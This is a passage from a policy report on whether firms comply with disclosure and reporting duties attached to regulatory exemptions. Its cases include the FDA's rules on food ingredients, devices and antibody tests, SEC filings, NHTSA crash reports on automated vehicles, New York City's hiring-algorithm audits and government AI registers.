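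The proposed rule would make notices mandatory and post them on a public list. Its terms are mild, as Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains:

- A company could sell a substance while the FDA reviewed the notice, because the agency accepts that it has no power to require approval first.
- Failing to notify would not by itself make the food illegal. It would be one factor in deciding which substances the FDA examines after release.
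- For a substance already on the market, a company could send a short form stating what the substance is and how it is used, without the reasons for thinking it safe.
- If a company asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, it would not have met the duty. That would close off the way out that 231 notices took.

Marler supports the rule but argues that the lentil product would still have shipped in April and made people ill in June, though with a better paper trail afterwards. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, written for Consumer Reports, make a similar complaint about older substances and doubt that the FDA has the staff to read what it would receive. From the other side, Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, argue that the agency already knew about some of the problem ingredients it cites, and that a notice duty applies only to firms that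 rely on the exemption. That last point fits tara flour well, because a company that has never assessed an ingredient has no conclusion to report.

Both criticisms seem right, but they concern the duty's ability to prevent the first injury. A list would do more to prevent later ones. If tara flour had been listed, the FDA could have looked up who else was using it, and a smoothie maker whose product contained it might have learned of the problem sooner. Thirty-three of Marler's other clients fell ill from those smoothies.

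The FDA puts the cost at about $10.5 million a year, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million. It gives no figure for the benefits because it has no data on how many people unapproved additives harm. A break-even calculation is impossible without that data, which a notice duty would help to supply.

New York nearly acted before the federal government. Its legislature passed a bill, by 106 to 32 in the Assembly and unanimously in the Senate, that would have made companies report the ingredients they had declared safe without telling the FDA, along with the scientific basis. The state would have published these reports. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026. Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026) reports that she wrote that food ingredients were more properly a federal matter, that the bill would cost the state millions of dollars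 it had not budgeted, and that the federal government was starting to meet many of the same aims. Her last point is only partly true for older ingredients, since the federal short form would not require the scientific basis. Comments on the federal rule close on 9 December 2026, and Marler expects that no company will have to notify the FDA before 2029.

This is the closest of the five cases to US clinical decision support software, because in both, firms decide whether their own products are exempt and the regulator has no list of those that are.

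### COVID-19 antibody tests

On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that it would not object if companies sold antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without the emergency authorisation the tests would otherwise need. To qualify for this enforcement discretion, a company had to validate the test itself, notify the FDA, and include a statement that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that its results should not be the sole basis for diagnosing an infection.

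Companies quickly notified the FDA, partly because it listed those that did on its website, which was useful advertising. Well over 100 tests were on sale within weeks, but only about a dozen had authorisation by early May. The other two conditions worked badly. In April the FDA warned that some companies were falsely claiming its approval or selling their tests as a way to diagnose COVID-19, both of which the printed statement was supposed to prevent.

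Validation was no better. Jeffrey Whitman and colleagues, writing in *Nature Biotechnology* later that year, compared a dozen tests on blood samples taken before the pandemic, which should all have been negative. The best test got every sample right, and the worst got 84% right. If 50 people in 1,000 have been infected, and a test catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 16% of the other 950, it will give 45 true positives and 152 false ones. About three out of four people who test positive will not have had the virus.

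The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May, after seven weeks. Commercial manufacturers then had ten business days to apply for authorisation, and the agency set minimum accuracy levels. It later took more than 200 tests off its website and stopped dozens of companies' products at the border.

Two of the officials responsible, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021 that the policy had been flawed, that some of the tests performed poorly, and that companies had marketed many of them in ways that conflicted with it. They concluded that the FDA should not let such tests on the market without authorising them. Their criticism carries weight because they had an interest in defending the decision, though officials who run a premarket review system may also be inclined to favour such review. The policy required companies to notify the FDA, which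 the rules for food ingredients do not, so the agency knew whom to write to when it changed its mind.

The case applies quite directly to AI software under FDA enforcement discretion, since the same agency relied on the firm's own validation. However, the emergency made careless sellers more common than in an ordinary year.

### Exempt securities offerings

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States normally has to register the offering with the SEC. Regulation D exempts private offerings, mostly to wealthy or institutional investors, and companies and funds raise more than $1 trillion a year under it. They must still file a short notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale, which lists the issuer and its executives, the exemption it claims and the amount it is raising.

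In 2013 SEC economists estimated compliance by checking Form D filings against other records, such as those that investment advisers and brokers have to file. As many as one offering in ten seemed to have no Form D. The share is probably higher across all offerings, because issuers that work with registered advisers have professional help and a regulator already watching. A start-up that raises money from a few investors has neither, and some start-ups have a reason not to file because competitors read the public list.

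The penalty for not filing is weak. Filing the form is not a condition of the most widely used exemption in Regulation D, and a company loses the right to use that exemption only if a court has already ordered it to obey the filing rule. The SEC seldom brings cases over the form alone, though in December 2024 it fined two companies and an investment adviser between $60,000 and $195,000 each for late or missing forms.

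Crowdfunding has had its own exemption since 2016. A company may raise a limited sum from ordinary people, currently up to $5 million in 12 months, through a website registered with the SEC. It has to file a disclosure document before it starts and an annual report with financial statements within 120 days of the end of each financial year. Companies file the first document because the website cannot list the offering without it, but many fail to file the annual report. The exact rate is hard to establish because a company that has closed down looks the same in the SEC's database as one that is ignoring the rule. The main automatic penalty is that a company with overdue reports cannot use the exemption again until it catches up, which does not deter a company that has no plans to raise more money this way.

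Form D is a model for a low-burden AI register entry, and the crowdfunding reports are a warning that sandbox participants may not file periodic reports. But unlike patients and job applicants, investors have a financial reason to chase a missing report.

### Commercial human spaceflight

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making rules to protect the people on board commercial spacecraft, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous event in flight. Congress wanted to give a new industry time to learn. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028. The FAA still requires each operator to have a license, in order to protect people on the ground.

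The operator still has two duties. It must tell each passenger in writing about the known hazards, the vehicle's safety record and that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and it must get the passenger's written consent. It must also notify the FAA of a mishap immediately and send a preliminary written report within five days.

The FAA publishes no compliance rate for consent forms or mishap reporting. An operator that skipped the forms would risk its licence, and they are easy to inspect because each flight carries only a handful of passengers. Mishap reporting usually works because a rocket failure is hard to hide. When an uncrewed Blue Origin rocket failed in September 2022, the FAA investigation ended with 21 corrective actions.

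A less visible event, however, was not properly disclosed. In July 2021, a Virgin Galactic flight carrying the company's founder, Richard Branson, left its assigned airspace for one minute and 41 seconds on the way down. The FAA found that the company had not reported this as required, and the public learned of it from a magazine article seven weeks after the flight. The FAA then grounded the company's spacecraft until it finished its inquiry.

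Little of this applies directly to AI, because space passengers choose to take the risk after receiving a written disclosure, while many people affected by an exempted AI system never choose the risk at all.

### Which duties did companies obey?

| Duty | Who can check it | What a firm risks | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on supplement labels | Any shopper | FDA enforcement, which is rare | 93% of sampled labels had it |
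| No disease claims on supplement labels | Any shopper | The FDA can treat the product as an unapproved drug | 80% of sampled labels obeyed |
| Notice of supplement claims | The FDA, if it can find the letter | Little | The FDA found notices for 17% of the sample |
| Reports of serious harm from supplements | Only the firm knows what it received | FDA enforcement | Reports tripled, but some firms held back hundreds |
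| Notice of food ingredients declared safe | Nobody | Nothing, as notice is voluntary | Perhaps 30–57% of substances |
| Validation and honest labelling of antibody tests | Laboratories; any buyer, for the label | Loss of the exemption | Poor enough to end the policy in seven weeks |
| Form D | The SEC, by comparing records | A fine, rarely | About 90% at best, among supervised issuers |
| Annual reports after crowdfunding | Anyone | No further crowdfunding until the firm catches up | Many missing |
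| Consent of space passengers | The FAA and the passengers | The licence | No published rate |

Ease of checking explains only part of the pattern. Supplement makers printed the disclaimer, which every shopper can see, but the notices meant for an FDA filing room were missing or defective. However, crowdfunded companies have also failed to file annual reports, even though anyone with a web browser can see that the reports are missing.

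The formal penalty for breaking a rule explains compliance less well than one might expect. In the inspector general's sample, the same labels were subject to two rules that a shopper could check equally well. Nine labels lacked the disclaimer, but 26 made forbidden disease claims, for which the legal consequence is to lose the exemption and be regulated as a drug. The difference is probably that a promise to prevent flu sells pills, while a disclaimer takes up only a few lines of small print. The threat of losing the exemption does little to deter a firm that expects nobody to enforce it.

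Disclosure conditions worked better when the firm needed something from whoever was checking. A crowdfunding company files its first document because it can't raise money otherwise, and stops filing once it has the money. Virgin Galactic could not fly until the FAA was satisfied. Many antibody test makers notified the FDA when doing so put them on an official list.

These comparisons are rough. Each compliance figure comes from a different kind of count, and duties that cost little to meet are often also the visible ones, so five cases cannot separate the effects of cost and visibility. The clearest evidence comes from supplement reporting, where only the law changed and the products and regulator stayed the same. Once reporting became mandatory, companies sent the FDA 596 reports in ten months, even though officials thought many firms were breaking the rule.

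## What has crash reporting shown about automated vehicles that nobody approves in advance?

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but it does not approve models before sale. No federal standard yet covers how well software drives. Most automated vehicles are therefore not exempted systems, although California and some other states require permits.

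In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The older reporting rules were of little use for this because companies reported quarterly, did not identify which vehicles had automation, and had to include a death only if someone had claimed or alleged a defect. The 2021 order has produced thousands of reports, which makes it the fullest test so far of post-market reporting for AI.

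### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after it was issued that April. It applies only to the roughly 106 car makers, software developers and fleet operators it names, so drivers and owners don't have to report crashes.

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road throughout. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. This stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control to the driver just before impact.

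| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An air bag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage of more than $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
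| Less damage, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, and it counts even if the company has not verified the facts. This trigger is broader than the one in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which covers harm the company "becomes aware of" but does not define awareness.

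NHTSA publishes most of each report, including the company, model, month and type of road. It removes personal information, and companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Those are the items an outsider would most need to work out why a crash happened. Without them, a reader might learn that a car hit a cyclist but not what the car was doing or whether the company has since replaced the software.

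A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the 2025 amendment relaxed

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user. They complained that this forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA conceded in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days, and that companies usually contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. Given that delay, the five-day deadline that replaced the one-day rule seems reasonable.

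The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes when the only trigger was a tow, exempted many minor collisions and stopped most duplicate reporting. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 for each of the 9,574 reports expected each year.

NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a report every month even if they had no crashes to declare, a cut that is harder to defend. It considered these reports an unnecessary burden, but they made companies confirm in writing that they had nothing to report. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, or may not have looked for them. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did not meaningfully address underreporting.

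### Cruise and Tesla

The most serious known breach involved Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, although its staff knew about it.

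In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to give NHTSA additional reports for at least two years, including its fleet size and mileage. That November, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Both sums were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. California had done more damage by suspending Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

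A regulator that measured compliance by counting reports would have recorded this one as filed. NHTSA could find the omission only by comparing the report with other evidence, such as video.

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into many crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla's receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October the agency sent Tesla a list of more than 100 suspect reports and asked when it had first learned of each crash and whether any older data remained unchecked (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The crash had been in the news, and Tesla attributed it to a drunk driver.

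Tesla's explanation matters legally because the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, not from the crash itself. If a software fault kept Tesla from learning of a crash, a report filed long afterward might still have been on time. This rule gives companies little reason to repair a faulty detection system quickly. If Tesla did have notice, a single report filed 90 days late could cost it about $2.5 million, more than Cruise's whole civil penalty, and 100 reports each filed 50 days late would reach the $139 million maximum. Tesla's answers were due in November 2025, but no penalty appears to have followed.

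### Why a count of crashes needs a denominator

Suppose that two robotaxi companies report the following in a year (the numbers are invented):

| | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 | 30 million | 2 |
| Company B | 12 | 2 million | 6 |

Company A has five times as many crashes as Company B but a third as many per mile. Chance alone probably does not explain the difference in rates, even though Company B's rate is based on only 12 crashes. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 2.6 crashes per million miles for A and about 3 to 10 for B. The public reports under NHTSA's order would give only the crash counts, because companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

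Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If a company's reports rise from 10 to 20 a month, its software may have got worse, or its fleet may have doubled.

Even adjusting for mileage would not make every comparison fair, because companies differ in how many crashes they detect. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of one only if the owner tells them. If two makers of Level 2 systems each had 100 serious crashes over the same number of miles, and one detected 95 while the other detected 20, the first would look almost five times as dangerous. This problem mainly affects privately owned cars, because robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely and their reports are probably much more complete.

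The data have other faults:

- Two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA assigns an identifier to link such reports, but it can be wrong or missing when a company enters a vehicle's details incorrectly.
- Companies have sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse.
- The 2025 amendment changed which crashes count, so a fall in reports after June 2025 does not show that the roads became safer.
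- City streets and motorways produce different kinds of crashes, and the reports do not show how many miles a fleet drove on each.

Several commenters on the order in 2026 wanted more context or independent checks. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare companies, and noted that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also rejected independent verification because this would slow the reports down and cost more, and said it already checks the reports against police reports, complaints and the news.

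NHTSA is right that an investigator can manage without mileage in every report. But the agency also has to decide which companies to investigate, and a rising crash rate is a better reason than a rising crash count. Reporting a monthly mileage total would take automated fleets little time. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report on automated driving systems spent half an hour a month on it, the total would be about 400 hours a year, or 2% of the present reporting burden. Mileage is harder to collect for Level 2 systems, because some manufacturers do not know how far their customers drive with the system on.

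Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which lets researchers calculate its crash rate. Companies with worse crash rates have less reason to publish their mileage.

### From reports to an investigation

Four crash reports filed under NHTSA's reporting order prompted the agency to open an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system. In each report, a Tesla crashed with the system on after entering an area of poor visibility caused by sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

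By July 2026 the investigation had reached an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. It covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. Tesla had removed radar from some of its cars in 2021. NHTSA had also demanded material related to an internal Tesla document about radar, to find out whether the company had recognised the weaknesses of relying on cameras.

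Four reports out of thousands were enough to start the investigation, without a crash rate per mile, because they had something specific in common. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but the investigation didn't open until nearly a year later, and more than two and a half years after the crash there had been no recall over the problem. Compared with these delays, the difference between a one-day and a five-day reporting deadline is minor.

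The order is much worse at detecting problems that do not end in a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA's head told self-driving car companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). If a robotaxi delays a rescue by blocking a fire engine but touches nothing, its operator has nothing to report under the order. Two months before he said this, NHTSA had declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. It relied instead on complaints and media coverage, which are more likely to reveal a blocked fire engine than a near miss that nobody films.

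Two federal projects could change this. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the administration is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Reports in return for an exemption

Some automated vehicles do need an exemption because their design doesn't meet a federal equipment standard. Under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations, NHTSA can temporarily let a company sell or deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles a year, and can attach conditions. In 2020 it granted Nuro an exemption for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people, and required the company to report on the vehicle's operation.

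In July 2026, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, received the first Part 555 exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA had previously let Zoox run the vehicles for demonstrations, but not for paid rides. In March, a Federal Register notice had invited public comment on the application and on possible conditions. The public was therefore consulted more about Zoox's exemption than Utah's medical board was about Doctronic.

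NHTSA exempted Zoox from eight standards on features such as mirrors, brakes and windscreen wipers because it judged the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and Zoox may not sell them to the public. Roy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, that Zoox must make additional reports on problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures.

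These terms fix two weaknesses of the general order. Zoox must report some failures that do not cause a crash, and it has a commercial reason to report well because it wants permission to do more. But the same incentive could lead it to play down borderline events, as with the automatic pause in Utah's newer pilots.

The exemption process may become easier. NHTSA has announced simpler guidance for applicants and a rule that would let it extend exemptions to vehicles built before the exemption was granted.

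Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, complies with all applicable standards. It began commercial service with the car in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on a judgement that some standards do not apply to such a vehicle.

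Tesla's reading of the standards may be defensible, since some of them were written for vehicles with human drivers. But if it prevails, the Cybercab will need no exemption and won't be subject to the 2,500-vehicle limit. Tesla will have to send NHTSA only the ordinary crash reports, while Zoox, whose vehicle is similar, must also report inappropriate stops. Other companies would then have good reason to certify their own designs instead of applying under Part 555, and NHTSA would lose its chance to attach reporting conditions.

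## Do organisations obey AI disclosure rules that are rarely enforced?

Most AI disclosure rules are enforced much less strongly than NHTSA's order on crash reports. Four have been in effect long enough to provide evidence of whether organisations comply: New York City's law on hiring algorithms, the US government's inventory of its own AI, a similar register in the UK, and the FDA's reports of harm from AI devices it has cleared.

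Apart from the waivers that US agencies grant themselves, these are weakly enforced rules rather than conditions of an exemption. There is therefore no evidence here of how a firm behaves when it has promised reports in return for an exemption. The record does give a fair idea of what happens when a legislature writes into law a duty that remains after an exemption, and nobody follows up.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

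New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

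The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies by publishing that figure.

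New York's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, much as providers do under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. Unlike the EU, New York does not require those who decide they fall outside the law to register.

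For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs and may not represent employers such as shops and warehouses.

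It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the data don't support that. *Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why a search might find nothing, and only some of them involve a breach:

| Why a student might find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, though the audit must still be public |
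| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes |

The compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the firms knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

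Some employers appear to have withheld audits because the results were unfavourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with two ratios below 0.8 and took it down before the students began.

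These employers may have calculated correctly that not publishing was the smaller risk. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a bad ratio on a public website as evidence, and discrimination cases can cost much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for a single violation, and it applies only if the city finds out. Some New York firms looked for problems, found one and then broke the duty to publish, which differs from the earlier worry that a duty to report might discourage firms from looking.

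Applicants got little information even from the employers that complied. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through an average of 19 pages before giving up. The audit reports were mostly tables with minimal explanation, and only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool collected.

### What the city did with complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and took an "education-first" approach (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

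A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests another reason for the lack of complaints. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

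The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the published audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and the public posting. The 32 came from lists of companies that had already published something, so the review covered the employers most likely to be obeying the law and could not have caught any that had published nothing.

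Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the city's reply is specific. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that checks only those who publish would not expect to see any.

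According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors, however, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the main obstacles to enforcement were money and priorities.

Both may be changing. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a data analysis division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). It is too early to tell how much of this effort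 will go into Local Law 144.

### The US government's list of its own AI

In December 2020 an executive order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use, and Congress later wrote the duty into law. Agencies were slow to obey. In December 2022 researchers at Stanford University reported that roughly half or more of the agencies had not filed an inventory. A year later the Government Accountability Office examined 23 agencies. Twenty had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information about every use, and two had listed systems that turned out not to be AI.

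The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) runs the inventory and has since tied it to safety rules. In 2024, under President Biden, its memorandum M-24-10 required safeguards for riskier uses and created a process for waiving them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2025, the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept the inventory and requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public.

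The inventory grew from 1,757 AI uses in 2024 to 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Some of the increase probably comes from better reporting. The Departments of Transportation and Education were absent from the consolidated list for 2024 and promised to publish their inventories later, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, so part of the apparent growth may come from late filers. NASA listed 340 uses in 2025, a rise of 330% according to the trade news site FedScoop, which implies about 80 the year before. The inventory doesn't show whether NASA quadrupled its use of AI in a year or searched harder for existing uses.

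The quality of the entries is still uneven. FedScoop reports that agencies left the type-of-use field blank in a significant portion of them. Agencies also decide for themselves which of their systems are high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent compilation by AI Analytics, counts 445 uses that agencies accepted as high-impact and another 110 that were presumed to be high-impact but that agencies declared were not. That is about one exclusion for every four uses placed under the safeguards. Some of these exclusions are surely justified. Unusually, outsiders can count them, which is impossible for New York employers or developers of US clinical decision support software.

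Waivers are the one real exemption among these rules. An agency that cannot or will not apply a safeguard waives it for its own system, and the remaining duty is to disclose the waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to provide information about the waivers they have granted. But OMB does not appear to have published a government-wide total, and GAO does not appear to have reviewed the 2025 inventory.

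For 2024, BABL AI reports, OMB gave agencies one-year extensions under the earlier memorandum for 206 uses that did not yet meet the safeguards. The agencies said they were struggling to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and finish impact assessments. The 206 extensions are the nearest available figure to a count of waivers, but they postpone safeguards rather than remove them. The figure does show that OMB can publish such a number.

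The documents behind the inventory entries are harder to see. The Department of Labor records how it meets the requirements for high-impact AI on a form that it keeps in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop's review of agencies' compliance plans, so a reader of the inventory can learn that an assessment should exist but may not be able to read it.

### The UK's algorithmic transparency records

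The UK has asked its public bodies to publish similar records since the beginning of 2022. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool, such as one that helps staff assess who is eligible for a benefit. Publishing was voluntary at first, and hardly any bodies took part.

In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), on the Data in government blog, reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. That leaves about six from the standard's first two years or so. The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy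 site. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

The rise did not depend on fines. Hale points out in *The Compliance Cut*, a critical newsletter, that the government says departments must publish but not what happens if they don't. A government promise probably mattered more. The government said that, by the end of 2025, departments would publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March 2025. According to the OECD article, they met the deadline.

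The promise left out the public bodies attached to departments, which also run algorithmic tools. It covered only tools that departments had identified, so if nobody in a ministry had noticed a spreadsheet that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks, leaving it out would not have counted against the target. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets departments withhold information where publication might endanger health and safety, hamper law enforcement, damage someone's commercial interests or help people game the system.

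These are reasonable grounds, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the steps for handling sensitive information. But the government does not appear to publish how many tools departments have withheld. The 125 published records would be close to a full account of the tools departments know about if five had been withheld, but not if 100 had. Publishing only the number withheld would reveal nothing useful to criminals, and the same is true of the closed part of the EU's register.

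In March 2026 officials also studied how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. But the records could increase trust and still leave out the tools people would most want to hear about.

### Reports of harm from AI medical devices

The FDA's reporting rules for devices have the strongest legal force of the four. They cover even a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA has also checked these products before sale, so it knows which devices exist and who makes them. Reporting ought therefore to work at least as well here as anywhere else in clinical AI.

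Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports in its public database for 2010–2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. They write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. This seems inconsistent with their own breakdown by product type, in which the top four types account for 82%. On either figure, most AI devices have few reports or none.

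*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* is a rough medical counterpart to *Null Compliance*. It covered devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 and found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of them. Manufacturers recalled 5.8%, but the two figures need not match, because a company can recall a device over a fault that has hurt nobody. Readers cannot tell whether the 95% of devices without reported adverse events are safe, little used, or harming people in ways that nobody connects with the software.

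The reports that do arrive are often incomplete, and more so than for other devices:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Some of these gaps come from users, not companies. The maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one customer refused to troubleshoot with its staff and another never answered its messages. The location matters particularly for AI because its accuracy can vary with the patients.

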